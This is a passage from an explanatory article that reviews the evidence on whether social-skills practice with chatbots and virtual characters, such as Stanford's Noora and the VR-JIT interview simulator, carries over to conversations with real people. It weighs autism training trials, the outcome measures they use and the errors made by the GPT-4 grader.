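# Practising Social Skills with Conversational Agents: Does It Transfer to Human Relationships?

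## What rehearsal with an agent is and how transfer is measured

A conversational agent is software that holds a spoken or written conversation with a user, as a chatbot, an animated character or a robot. Psychologists and computer scientists have built many such agents so that autistic or socially anxious people can practise conversation before, or instead of, trying it with other people. Rehearsal means practising a social exchange with an agent to do it better with people later.

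Practice with a conversational agent is meant to improve how people interact with other people afterwards. A teenager who answers an animated classmate perfectly but still says nothing to real classmates has only learned to use the software. Researchers have measured this transfer in such different ways that the same training can look like a success or a failure depending on which score a reader picks.

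### Two groups with different problems

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects, among other things, how a person communicates and reads social situations. Politis, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *The development of the conversation skills assessment tool*, list the conversational difficulties that earlier studies report in autistic people: irrelevant detail, abrupt changes of topic, few openings of their own, few follow-up questions. An autistic person may not know that a colleague who mentions a bad day expects a question back. Or they may know it as a rule and not produce it in the two seconds available. (Whether they should have to learn the non-autistic rule at all is disputed, since misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs both ways.)

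Social anxiety is a strong fear of other people's judgement. A socially anxious person may know exactly what to say to the colleague but be too afraid to say it. More instruction does little for such a person. The usual psychological treatment is exposure, which means facing the feared situation repeatedly.

Many people both lack social skills and feel anxious in social situations. Tseng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplasticity-Based Targeted Cognitive Training as Enhancement to Social Skills Program*, point to heightened anxiety among autistic teenagers and add that isolation may make it worse. Still, the two problems require different evidence. If an agent teaches autistic children a reply they did not know, that is almost no evidence about whether it would help an anxious adult who already knows the reply.

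### Training by people, and the case for adding a machine

Most agents for autistic users are modelled on social skills training, which human trainers have delivered for decades. The trainer explains and demonstrates a social behaviour, and the learner tries it in role-play. The trainer then comments on the attempt and sets practice for the learner to do before the next session.

PEERS, the Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills from the University of California, Los Angeles, has probably been tested in more trials than any other social skills programme for autistic adolescents. It runs for 16 weeks in groups, with a parent or caregiver assisting, and covers skills such as starting a conversation, keeping it going and making friends. Every week the teenagers have homework to do with real peers. Practitioners have used PEERS in over eighty countries, according to *Evaluating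 the Effectiveness of Culturally Adapted Persian-Translated PEERS®* (Motamed, Alaghband-rad and colleagues, 2025).

An agent typically takes over the role-play in this package, and sometimes the feedback, but not the homework, which is the part that happens among people. This is one reason developers usually offer agents as a supplement.

Group training is also in short supply. The three clinical sites that Tseng and colleagues recruited from kept waiting lists for PEERS because group places and times were limited, and the programme takes up a lot of a family's time. An Italian trial protocol, *In-person UCLA-PEERS® program for adolescents with autism spectrum disorder in Italy*, describes group training as still hard to find in routine services. Software can repeat the same remark fifty times in an evening, at the user's own pace and without embarrassment over clumsy answers. This makes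 practice more accessible and comfortable, but it is of little use if it changes nothing outside the exercise.

### Transfer

Transfer, which clinicians call "generalisation", is the use of a practised skill with people, places or topics that were not part of the practice. Near transfer is use in situations very similar to the practice, as when a child who has learned to greet one animated classmate greets another. Far transfer is use in situations unlike the practice, as when the child greets a new neighbour in the lift. Maintenance is distinct from transfer and refers to whether the gain lasts after practice stops.

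*An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), by the behaviour analysts Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer, framed the clinical discussion of transfer. They reviewed research on behavioural treatment and found that the most common approach to transfer was what they called "train and hope", in which trainers teach a behaviour and then check whether it appears elsewhere. Stokes and Baer thought that trainers should plan for transfer from the start, and they collected techniques for doing so. Trainers can teach many varied examples, vary the training conditions, and bring features of the real setting into the training room. They can also choose behaviours that other people will reward without being asked. For example, a kind reply to a tired friend tends to make the conversation warmer, which may help maintain the habit after training ends.

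By this standard, a program that drills one sentence from one character in one virtual room is almost purely "train and hope."

The line between near and far transfer is vague. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this vagueness for a century of fruitless argument over whether far transfer occurs, with researchers comparing "apples and oranges". They replaced the single line with nine dimensions. Three describe what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance that counts as success, and the demand on memory. The other six describe how far the new context is from the old one in field of knowledge, physical place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (such as speech versus writing).

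The demand on memory matters a great deal in conversation. A learner who sees a prompt and three possible replies only has to pick one. At a family dinner, nobody prompts the learner to offer sympathy, so they have to notice the moment, remember what to do and then do it. A learner who can use a skill in a new room with a new partner may still fail to use it without a prompt. Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single effect size for far transfer makes no sense. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but many of the conditions that matter most remained untested.

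### Five outcome levels

A coarser scale with five levels is enough for comparing agents. One small skill, replying when someone says "I had an awful day", can illustrate all five.

1. Scores inside the tool. An animated character speaks the line, the user answers "I'm sorry, what happened?", and the program marks the answer correct. The user was waiting for the line and knew that a kind reply was the point of the exercise.
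2. Staged role-play with a person. A researcher plays a colleague and says the line across a table, and a rater scores the answer. The partner is now human, but the user still knows that this is a test.
3. An arranged but natural conversation. The user chats for ten minutes with somebody they have just met, who lets slip at some point that the day has been awful. The researchers set up the meeting. The user does not know which remark they care about.
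4. Daily behaviour, as other people observe or report it. The user's sister comes home, drops her bag and says "Don't even ask." A parent, teacher or observer records what the user does on occasions like this one.
5. Life outcomes. The user makes a friend, keeps one, or gets and holds a job. A kind reply may contribute a little, along with luck, the local labour market and the behaviour of everybody else involved.

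Each level is further from the practice than the one before, but the evidence does not necessarily get better. A parent who fills in a questionnaire after driving a child to training for four months is reporting on daily life, which is level 4, but has strong reasons to see improvement. A rater who watches a video of a level 3 conversation without knowing who had the training may be more reliable.

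A Dutch trial shows how the two can differ. Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018), in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, studied 135 autistic children aged 8 to 13. A clinician gave 72 of them eight weekly group lessons on other people's thoughts and feelings, while the other 63 were on a waiting list. Between two psychological tests, the experimenter said, as if in passing, "I'm really looking forward to tomorrow!", or looked past the child and said "Huh?!" Two raters who did not know which children had taken the lessons scored the responses on video. "That sounds like fun" earned 5 points, "Where are you going?" 4, a nod or an "OK" 3, a look without a reply 2, and silence or an unrelated remark 1.

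The trained children's average score rose from 3.34 to 3.60, while the waiting children's fell from 3.47 to 3.42. The effect was small, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out children with missing scores. The observed replies also had no reliable relation to what parents reported about the same children's empathy. Holopainen and colleagues suggest that parents may be describing the child's general character, while the observation captures one moment with an adult stranger.

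Observation is also laborious, which helps explain why it is rare. Politis and colleagues wanted to score ordinary conversations with three young autistic adults before and after practice in a virtual world. They found no suitable instrument, so they built their own, with seven items. Two teams of coders had to work through 12 videos in several rounds to reach acceptable agreement.

### What training by people achieves

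Agents should not be held to a higher standard than human trainers have met, so results from human-led training are a useful comparison. *Efficacy of Group Social Skills Interventions for Youth with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Gates, Kang and Lerner, 2017) pooled 19 randomised trials and separated the results by who supplied them. It reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

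The effect across all sources was medium (0.51). It was 0.92 in young people's own reports, 0.47 in parents' and 0.40 in observers', while teachers' reports showed no reliable effect. The large self-reported gain came from knowledge. Participants reported much larger gains in knowing what skilled social behaviour is (1.15) than in doing it (0.28).

The result for teachers may mean that the skills never reached the classroom, or that a teacher with a full class does not notice when one pupil starts asking follow-up questions. Observer data should show which explanation is right, but only five studies in the meta-analysis had any, according to a later trial report, *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder*. Those five used different instruments, one of them a five-minute puzzle game between mother and child. In the later trial, parents and teachers knew who had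 received the training, which the report acknowledges as a weakness.

The findings of other reviews also depend on who reports the outcomes. Wolstencroft, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Group Social Skills Interventions, and Meta-analysis of Outcomes*, analysed only trials that used one of two parent questionnaires. They found a large effect on the Social Responsiveness Scale, which covers autistic traits in everyday life. *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a review of trials with autistic adolescents, found that more than half of the reported social results came from the adolescents' own answers immediately after the programme ended.

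Recent trials of PEERS fit the pattern, with some encouraging exceptions. The Polish one, *Effects of Social Skills Training for Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum*, compared 12 trained teenagers with 17 on a waiting list. Scores on a test of social knowledge rose from 16.3 to 24.8 in the trained group and from 15.8 to 17.2 in the waiting group. The trained teenagers also reported more get-togethers with peers, up from 1.3 to 4.5, while the waiting group reported fewer than before. This result is more interesting than another rating because it counts real events, but the teenagers had just spent 16 weeks hearing that get-togethers are important, which may have affected what they reported. Parents' ratings of autistic traits fell from 115.5 to 88.8 in the trained group, but that group had started about 20 points above the waiting group, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average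 with or without treatment.

A waitlist control is a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the study, so it does not control for attention or expectation. The Dutch trial of PEERS, *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version*, used a harder test by giving the comparison group a different programme, called ROAD. Parents in both groups reported improvement over time on one general questionnaire about social skills, as one would expect if taking part in any programme, or growing older, accounts for part of the usual gain. The PEERS group did better on the adolescents' own ratings of their social skills and on parents' ratings of social impairment (p = 0.02 for each). This is better evidence than a waitlist trial can provide, though the ratings still came from people who were in the programme or had a child in it.

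The gap between knowing social skills and using them is clearest in a population outside autism. *Investigating a caregiver-assisted social skills group programme* describes an earlier randomised trial of PEERS with adolescents who had brain injuries or cerebral palsy. They gained 6.8 points more than the control group on the knowledge test and were still 8.1 points ahead at 26 weeks, but the groups did not differ on the main outcome, a social skills questionnaire. Parents reported about four times as many invited get-togethers at 26 weeks, but the confidence interval, from 1 to 16, is too wide for this result to be reliable.

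In the 2025 trial by Tseng and colleagues, 62 autistic teenagers received PEERS with a brain-training app, PEERS with ordinary video games, or the app alone. Scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale improved over time across the whole sample, which included 19 teenagers who had no group training. PEERS with the app did better than the other two treatments on some subscales. The trial had no untreated group, so it is hard to say how much of the shared improvement any of the treatments caused.

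Human-led training still teaches people what to do, and they remember it for months. Parents and participants often report some change in behaviour, though independent observers have rarely checked. An agent that produced the same results would be doing about as well as the trainers it imitates.

### One trial, two answers

The largest early trial of virtual characters for autistic children shows how much the choice of measure matters. Ip, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Enhance emotional and social adaptation skills for children with autism spectrum disorder*, tested a programme of 28 sessions over 14 weeks at City University of Hong Kong. The children practised with virtual characters in a CAVE, a small room with computer images projected on four sides, which showed scenes from a Hong Kong child's everyday life. One scenario taught relaxation, four rehearsed social situations and one combined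 the lessons.

Yuan and Ip (2018), in *Using virtual reality to train emotional and social skills in children*, describe a session in which three or four children reviewed earlier lessons with a trainer, entered the CAVE one at a time with the trainer guiding them, and then discussed as a group how to use the skills in real life. Rehearsal with characters was therefore only one part of the training, and the study design cannot separate its effect from that of the conversations with the trainer before and after. The technology also did little to improve access. Of the 127 children referred by schools, 29 could not take part because of scheduling, since every family had to travel to the university.

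The analysis covered 36 trained children and 36 on a waiting list. The main measures were two parts of the Psychoeducational Profile, a standard assessment for autistic children. The trained group's average score rose from 20.2 to 21.8 on social reciprocity, the give and take of interaction, and from 18.9 to 20.2 on expression of emotion. Both gains were significantly larger than the waiting group's (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025, respectively).

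Ip and colleagues found no significant improvement on the trial's other measures. Karami, Koushki and colleagues (2021) give effect sizes for these measures in their meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Virtual/Augmented Reality–Based Therapeutic Interventions on Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Several come from the Adaptive Behavior Assessment System, a questionnaire about everyday functioning that a parent, teacher or other caregiver normally completes.

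| Measure in the Ip trial | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Social reciprocity (Psychoeducational Profile) | 0.47 |
| Expression of emotion (Psychoeducational Profile) | 0.44 |
| Recognising emotion in faces | 0.26 |
| Recognising emotion in eyes | 0.14 |
| Everyday communication (Adaptive Behavior) | 0.13 |
| Everyday social behaviour (Adaptive Behavior) | −0.23 |
| Leisure (Adaptive Behavior) | −0.24 |
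| Self-direction (Adaptive Behavior) | −0.48 |
| Use of community places and services (Adaptive Behavior) | −0.64 |

The minus signs mean that the trained children scored worse than the waiting ones. This does not necessarily mean that virtual reality harmed them. For most of the controlled trials, Karami and colleagues compared only the scores after training, so a group that started lower would show a negative effect even if it had not changed. The figures do, however, show no clear benefit in daily life.

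Karami and colleagues accidentally count one trial twice in their meta-analysis, with very different results. They list the Ip trial among their controlled trials and average all nine of its measures, getting −0.05, or effectively zero. They also list an article by Yuan and Ip as a separate trial of a single one-hour session, but it reports results from the same trial and the same 72 children. Its average is 0.60 because it includes only the two measures that improved.

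The comparison group matters as much as the measure. Among the studies that Karami and colleagues collected, the effect of virtual reality training on social and communication skills was 0.68 in those that only tested people before and after training. In trials with a control group, the effect was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.23, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Yuan and Ip report that many parents in Hong Kong found their children readier to greet neighbours and relatives, and that teachers saw pupils starting to make new friends. These remarks describe the hoped-for transfer, but they come from a communication log with adults who knew about the training. The questionnaire, which allowed a comparison with children still waiting for the training, did not confirm them. It may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small increase in greetings. A count of greetings by an observer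 who did not know which children had been trained would have helped, but the trial did not include one.

The team's next study, *Enhance Affective Expression and Social Reciprocity for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Ip, Wong and colleagues, 2022), moved the training into schools and onto headsets. It had 30 sessions, and a child spent seven or eight minutes of each in the headset. In one scene, a virtual classmate has lost his wallet, and the child should comfort him instead of teasing him. The child responds by reading out one of the displayed replies and touching it. This is close to "I had an awful day", but requires minimal memory because the child can see the replies.

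Closures during the COVID-19 pandemic cut the sample to 107 children, and the researchers had assigned whole schools, not individual children, to training or waiting. Social reciprocity rose from 18.6 to 20.4 in the trained group and fell from 20.7 to 19.7 in the waiting group. The difference remained after adjustment for the groups' unequal starting scores. Teachers' written comments were again positive. The researchers measured outcomes with the same two parts of the Psychoeducational Profile, but this time without a questionnaire on everyday behaviour. As they write, "we did not measure the transfer of skills to real life".

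## Noora, a chatbot that drills empathetic replies

Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, shows users a remark such as "My current job is too stressful" and has them answer in their own words, whereas children in the Hong Kong headset scenes read their replies off the screen. GPT-4, a large language model (software that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce and judge writing), then grades the answer. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Noora that measured the results in conversation with a person.

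Lynn Koegel, a clinical professor at Stanford, had already taught the same skill without software. In her team's one-to-one programme, a clinician and an autistic adult watched a recording of the adult's conversation from the week before. When the adult had missed a chance to show empathy, such as after a remark about a twisted ankle, the two used a diagram to work out what the adult could have said. Every participant improved a great deal, and the gains lasted and carried over to conversations in natural settings. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, reports that someone from the technology industry suggested automating this work to Koegel after she gave a conference talk.

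### One exchange from start to finish

The program begins each exchange by displaying one of about 330 statements and reading it aloud. The user clicks "positive", "neutral" or "negative" to rate the feeling in the statement, and learns at once whether the rating was right. The designers put this step first to steer the user towards a fitting reply.

Next, the program asks for that reply, and the user types or speaks it. GPT-4 marks it correct or incorrect and writes a comment. If the user answers the remark about the stressful job with "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?", GPT-4 marks the reply correct and confetti falls down the screen. If the user answers "Well mine isn't", GPT-4 marks it incorrect, and the comment opens with encouragement, such as "almost there", and explains that the user may seem not to care. A model answer below the comment expresses sympathy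 and asks whether the speaker is looking for a new job.

The research team wrote the model answers by hand. They wrote some of the statements and generated others with a language model, then checked and edited all of them. GPT-4 therefore produces only the grade and the comment during a session.

Grading needs a language model because a remark about a stressful job has too many good replies to list. The researchers gave GPT-4 instructions and a few example replies with suitable feedback to imitate. To get these examples, they had a language model play users with different personalities, whose replies ranged from warm to cold. They then picked out the difficult cases and wrote the feedback they wanted for each. Twenty autistic adolescents and adults also tried an early version, and their comments led the researchers to add the confetti and give the statements a clearer emotional tone.

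### Why Noora does not chat

Each exchange ends after the feedback. The user cannot pick a topic or carry on talking, although GPT-4 could have kept up a conversation.

Koegel and her colleagues had two reasons for ruling this out. First, language models sometimes produce fluent nonsense, and a learner who is unsure what a normal reply sounds like would have trouble spotting it. Pre-written statements and model answers make such errors less likely. Second, they worried that users would become attached to the chatbot. They cite research suggesting that autistic adults may trust chatbots very readily and could become more isolated as a result, which is also the main worry about open-ended companion chatbots. Koegel says in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that the team does not want the AI to become anyone's friend or companion.

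These are sensible precautions, but they remove a lot of what makes conversation hard. When told that the speaker had stepped on a dog's tail, one user replied, "Sorry to hear that. Is he feeling any better now?" This was a good question, but the user never got an answer. Noora's users do not practise following up, changing the subject or ending a conversation. They also never have to notice that a remark calls for sympathy, because the program stops after every remark and prompts them to reply.

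Stokes and Baer recommended using many varied examples to plan for transfer. Noora's 330 statements about jobs, pets, parents and headaches meet that recommendation well, but the conditions of practice hardly vary.

### The trial

Koegel and her colleagues recruited autistic people aged 11 to 35 who could hold a 20-minute conversation but replied with empathy at no more than 60% of the opportunities to do so. They paired adolescents with adolescents and adults with adults, then used a computerised coin flip to assign one member of each pair to Noora and the other to a waiting list. Each group had 15 people, 13 of them male, with an average age of about 18. The oldest person who used Noora was 26, so the trial provides no evidence about people in their thirties.

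The researchers asked each user for 200 exchanges over four weeks, at ten a day, five days a week. After the first session, they did not contact the users until it was time to schedule the second conversation. Twelve of the 15 users did more than the researchers asked, completing between 259 and 389 exchanges each. Two stopped at around 150 and one at 55. That is good attendance for software that people used alone at home, though they were volunteers, and nearly all had said they wanted to get better at socialising.

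Before and after the four weeks, each participant talked by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist in special education or behaviour analysis. The specialist chatted informally and mentioned at least two pieces of good news and three of bad news, such as "I woke up with a really bad headache this morning". A scorer then marked each reply from the recording. "Bummer" or "Oh no!" was enough to pass as a reply to "I had the worst day today". "Uh huh", "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" and silence all failed.

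| Group | Empathetic replies before | Empathetic replies after | Out of five openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noora (15 people) | 16.67% | 50.94% | from 0.8 to 2.5 |
| Waiting list (15 people) | 28.87% | 31.40% | from 1.4 to 1.6 |

In a conversation with the minimum of five openings, the average Noora user went from about one empathetic reply to two or three, while the average person on the waiting list stayed between one and two. These counts are approximate because the specialist could add more openings.

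Koegel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.62, which isn't directly comparable to the Hedges' g values from the reviews of human-led training because it uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is conventionally considered large. The test statistic behind it (U = 35) is easier to interpret. If each Noora user is paired with each person from the waiting list, there are 225 pairs. The Noora user improved more in 190 of them (84%) and the person from the waiting list in 35, counting each tie as half for each side.

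Individual gains varied widely around the average. At least two users went from 20% to 100%, while about a third of the group improved only slightly. One of the two had answered a remark about a twisted ankle with "Um, um, um, I don't know what to say." Four weeks later, when the specialist mentioned a friend who had fallen off a horse and broken her shoulder, the same person said they were sorry to hear it and asked whether the friend needed surgery.

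### How well the result holds up

Because of a software fault, the first ten people randomly assigned to Noora also saw statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers replaced them with ten others, whom they matched with the control group in the order in which people finished their measures. Dropping the first ten is understandable, since they had in effect used a different program. But the paper does not describe any randomisation of the replacements. If there was none, two thirds of the Noora group was not randomly assigned, and people who enrolled later may have differed from those who enrolled earlier. The results of the original ten would have been worth publishing as well, because they had also practised, though with a more mixed set of statements.

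The groups also started 12 points apart, with the Noora group lower. Some of that group's larger gain may have occurred because extreme scores tend to move towards the average on retesting. One way to check is to compare only the final scores. The Noora group finished 19.5 points ahead, or about one reply in five. With so few people and such scattered scores, a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the final scores alone do not establish a difference.

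If we compare gains instead, the Noora group is almost 32 points ahead, or about one and a half replies in five. An analysis that adjusted for starting scores, like the one in the second Hong Kong trial, would normally give a result between the two figures. The effect is probably real, but probably smaller than the headline numbers.

The paper gives the Noora group's mean gain as 37.67 points, but 50.94 minus 16.67 is 34.27. Everyone completed both conversations, so the two figures should match, as they do for the waiting list (2.53). At least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The difference amounts to less than a fifth of a reply and does not affect the overall result, but Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) gave the public the higher figure, rounded to 38 percent.

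The scoring was fairly careful. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know whether the participant had used Noora. A second scorer, who also did not know, scored 20 of the 60 recordings and agreed with the first scorer on 88% of the replies. The paper describes only the specialist and the second scorer as unaware, so the first scorer may have known.

A harder problem is that the test closely resembled the practice. Veeva's *improving social communication in individuals with asd using ai* reproduces the registered protocol, in which the conversation partner knows about the experiment and supplies at least five openings for the practised skill. Participants who have spent a month answering hundreds of short remarks about other people's good and bad days then hear at least five more on a video call with the research team, and could easily guess that a reply is wanted. The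 test is a level 3 conversation, arranged but natural, with a good deal of level 2 role-play, and it shows only near transfer.

The video call used as the test did differ from practice in some ways. Nobody asked users to rate a remark before replying or told them when to reply. Nine of the 15 users had practised entirely or almost entirely by typing, but in the call they had to answer the specialist aloud, in the middle of a conversation about other things. Koegel and her colleagues found no significant relation between how users had practised and how well they did in the call.

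One participant's scores hint at what the practice may have done. In the first conversation, this person responded with empathy to 20% of the openings. In the first 50 exchanges with Noora, the figure was 88%. They could evidently produce a suitable reply when a program asked for one, almost from the start, but rarely did so when a remark simply came up. Recognising the feeling was not the difficulty for the group as a whole either, since users rated the statements correctly 93% of the time. (A 2026 review of randomised trials, *AΙ-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, nonetheless summarises the trial as one in which participants learned to recognise other people's emotions.)

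Progress inside the program was modest. The researchers compared each user's first 50 replies with the last 50, leaving out one person who had done only 55. Ten of the 14 improved, by an average of 13 percentage points, while one stayed level and three got slightly or clearly worse. If the 13 points describe only the ten who improved, as the wording suggests, the average for all 14 was about 8. The gain with a human partner was several times larger than the gain in the program. If people were learning a new skill in the program and carrying part of it over, one would expect the larger gain to be in the program.

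Noora may have built a habit, so that people who already knew how to respond did so more often when somebody mentioned a headache. Or they may have learned from four weeks of practice what the researchers were looking for. In that case, a single sentence of advice before the second call ("when I tell you how I feel, please respond to it") might have achieved much the same. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because the waiting list received no such advice. A third group that received the advice but not the software would have been easy to add.

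The score also covers only replies to planned openings. Somebody who learned to say "I'm so sorry to hear that" after all bad news and "Fun!" after all good news could get 100%. Koegel and her colleagues don't report whether the specialists found the later conversations more pleasant, which is presumably closer to what most users want from the practice.

### When the grader is wrong

Noora's users practise alone, so only GPT-4 judges their replies. To check its judgements, two human raters assessed 300 of the nearly 4,000 replies from the trial. The sample included 20 replies from each user, half marked correct by Noora and half marked incorrect, where there were enough of each. The raters agreed with Noora 85% of the time.

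One disagreement concerned a reply to the statement "I've been feeling really stressed out lately". A user answered, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Both raters thought this was fine, but Noora marked it incorrect and commented, "By saying 'Me too' you're pivoting the focus onto yourself." It advised the user to acknowledge the speaker's feeling first, although the user had already done so.

Noora gave similar feedback in the other examples. One user replied to a statement about paying the rent with two friendly questions and a comment that the speaker must be very grown up. Noora objected to the number of questions and said the compliment could be condescending. Another user responded to a wish to see the world by saying, in faulty grammar, that it was great and that they would like to travel to China. Noora asked for a clearer sentence. When asked to suggest relaxing music, one user said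 they loved classical music, and Noora told them to name composers.

In each of these cases Noora was stricter than the raters. Koegel and her colleagues acknowledge this tendency, especially with faulty grammar, and note that clinicians often reward an attempt. The 85% agreement may understate the problem for users. Noora and the raters disagreed on 45 of 300 replies. If all 45 were good replies that Noora had rejected, about three in ten of the rejections in the sample were mistaken. The published figures do not give the actual split, so this is an upper limit. If most errors are mistaken rejections, the overall error rate in everyday use should be lower than 15%, because most users got far more replies right than wrong, while the raters' sample was deliberately balanced.

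A wrong rejection does more harm here than in a spelling program, because "me too" is often the kindest thing to say among friends, and a learner who trusts the grader may stop saying it. Some of the improvement in scores inside the tool may also come from users working out which replies GPT-4 rates highly. The blog Autism Answers Back, in *Noora*, objects more broadly that the program teaches only one side of a conversation to empathise.

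The comments were better than the grades. The raters found 95% of the comments relevant, reasonable and inoffensive, and none of the 300 was toxic. When one teenager swore at the program, it replied that such language was unacceptable. The grader was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a newer model might well do better, but someone would still have to decide which replies are good enough before counting its errors.

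### Confidence and maintenance

Both groups also filled in a questionnaire about how confident they felt in conversation. The table shows how many of the 15 people in each group chose "confident" or "very confident" before and after the four weeks.

| Part of a conversation | Noora | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to others' fortune or misfortune | 7 → 9 | 6 → 4 |
| Asking questions to keep it going | 3 → 9 | 3 → 6 |
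| Starting it | 3 → 6 | 3 → 6 |
| Ending it | 7 → 6 | 1 → 4 |
| Social conversation overall | 4 → 7 | 4 → 5 |

Koegel and colleagues call these results "somewhat mixed" and report no statistical test of them. The number of people confident in the practised skill rose by two in the Noora group and fell by two on the waiting list, a small difference for groups of this size. The largest rise was in confidence in asking questions, which may be a by-product of the practice because Noora's model answers often contain a question. But confidence in starting a conversation doubled in both groups, although the people on the waiting list had only taken part in one video call and waited for the next.

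The questionnaire is a poor measure of social anxiety. Its only item on the subject is about how anxious people feel when they talk to peers, but the answers range from "very insecure" to "very confident". Only four of the 30 participants had a recorded anxiety condition.

Eleven of the 15 users agreed that they could use the skills regularly in conversation, and ten were satisfied with their improvement. These self-reports are the trial's only evidence about daily life, and no parent, friend or colleague rated the users' behaviour.

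The researchers also did not measure whether the gains lasted. They held the second conversation as soon as the practice period ended, and there was no later one. A few people with small or no gains used Noora for another four weeks, and all of them improved further. This is a reason to test longer courses, but it does not show that gains last after practice stops. Lasting gains were reported for Koegel's face-to-face programme, but in that programme a clinician went through each person's own conversations with them every week. The paper gives employment and relationships as the reasons for teaching the skill, but leaves the effects on them to future research.

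### Three interns in a hospital

Koegel and Monica Lam, the Stanford computer scientist whose group helped build Noora, later worked with the employment researcher Paul Wehman and others to study its use in a workplace. According to Dolan, three autistic hospital interns aged 19 to 22 used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week.

The study used a multiple baseline design instead of a control group. In this design, researchers measure everyone repeatedly from the start but begin each person's training at a different time. If each person's score stays flat until their own training begins and then jumps, a shared cause, such as a friendlier supervisor or growing familiarity with the hospital, is unlikely to explain the change. This can be persuasive even with only three people.

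Job coaches tested the interns in brief conversations, in person or over the phone. They mentioned a mistake at work or said that they felt overwhelmed, then recorded the intern's reply. The first intern responded with empathy about half the time before training and 75 to 100% of the time afterwards. The second averaged 29% before training and scored consistently high afterwards. The third gave mostly short, literal answers before training and eventually reached 90%, improving markedly once he could speak his replies to Noora instead of typing them.

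That detail makes the third case harder to interpret, because two things changed for him, the training and then the way he practised. It is also slightly at odds with the randomised trial, where typing and speaking seemed to work equally well, though 15 people are too few to rule out that the difference matters a lot for some of them.

The internship study comes closer to daily life than the video calls did, because the interns were at work and the remarks came without warning from people who were part of the job. But the coaches planted the remarks, which were of the kind that Noora drills. The coaches also recorded the replies, and because they worked with the interns every week, they probably knew when the training had started. Dolan doesn't report what the interns said when a nurse or a porter complained about the day and no coach was listening, which would be level 4 evidence, or whether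 any of them got a job afterwards, which would be level 5.

### The larger trial

The 30 people in the randomised trial are part of a much larger planned study. FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, a copy of the registry entry last reviewed in June 2026, lists the same registration number and an estimated 540 participants. The entry covers several modules, each for a different social skill, with short daily practice over four weeks. Koegel told Dolan that the team has built modules for skills including asking questions, talking the right amount and giving compliments.

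No results from the larger group have appeared. Another copy of the entry, on the site Syfrah, still showed Stanford as recruiting in May 2026. The published evidence on Noora so far comes from 18 people who used it, in studies run by teams that included its developers. Koegel also edits the journal that published the randomised trial, though she took no part in handling the paper. She is also a partner in a private autism consultancy.

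With 540 participants, the researchers could test whether the gain holds when people are properly randomised and the groups are balanced at the start. They could also see who benefits, which matters because a third of users barely improve. But according to the trial-search site Power, the registered outcomes are the same kind of conversation sample and a scale of social validity, which measures how acceptable and useful people find the training. The control group is again a waiting list. Neither outcome would show whether users still respond with empathy months later, or whether the people around them notice a change.

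## Practising job interviews with a virtual hiring manager

The published studies of Noora do not report whether any participants found work. Researchers testing an older program, Virtual Reality Job Interview Training (VR-JIT), followed their trainees for six months and counted how many found jobs, checking payslips in one trial. SIMmersion, an American software company, developed the program for adults with disabilities. Matthew Smith, now a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, led most of the trials.

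A job interview is easier to rehearse than most conversations because one person asks nearly all the questions, and many of them are predictable. Interviews are also hard to avoid. Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (2023) report in *Psychometric properties of the mock interview rating scale for autistic transition-age youth* that about 90% of employed autistic young people in American pre-employment services had an interview before they got their jobs.

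### An interview with Molly Porter

Despite its name, VR-JIT runs on an ordinary computer without a headset. The trainee reads short lessons, picks one of eight jobs at a fictional company called Wondersmart and fills in an online application. Then the trainee meets the hiring manager, Molly Porter, played by an actor in filmed clips. The application affects her questions, so a trainee who declares a criminal conviction can expect to be asked about it.

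Molly asks a question, and the screen shows several possible answers. The trainee either speaks one into a microphone or clicks on it. Smith (2025) explains in *Improving Employment and Reducing Recidivism among Prison Offenders* that the program then selects Molly's next line using probabilities that depend on the difficulty level, the conversation so far and how well she and the trainee are getting on. Molly is friendly on the easy level, direct on the medium one and stern on the hard one. An inappropriate answer can change her manner and her later questions, which is an advantage over Noora's one-reply exchanges.

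An on-screen coach called SIMantha gives a thumbs up or down after an answer, and the trainee can press a help button to see what was wrong. Afterwards the trainee can replay the interview and read a transcript with good answers in green, bad ones in red and neutral ones in black. One bad answer is about a conviction: "It was for assault, but it was just a misunderstanding." The feedback explains that the applicant doesn't seem sorry, so Molly, the virtual hiring manager, will worry about another assault.

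Each interview gets a score out of 100, and a score of 90 or more brings up the message "You got the job!" In the later trials, trainees moved from easy to medium after three interviews if they had scored 90. Otherwise they had two more attempts and then moved up anyway. The same rule applied between medium and hard, so a trainee could reach the hard level without having mastered the easy one.

The program offers much more practice than most job services can. In the two Michigan prisons where Smith's team tested it, the men had averaged less than one mock interview with an instructor. A staff member at one prison said a colleague was responsible for about 1,400 prisoners. The men who used VR-JIT completed 11 virtual interviews on average and spent just under three hours talking with Molly.

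### Choosing an answer or giving one

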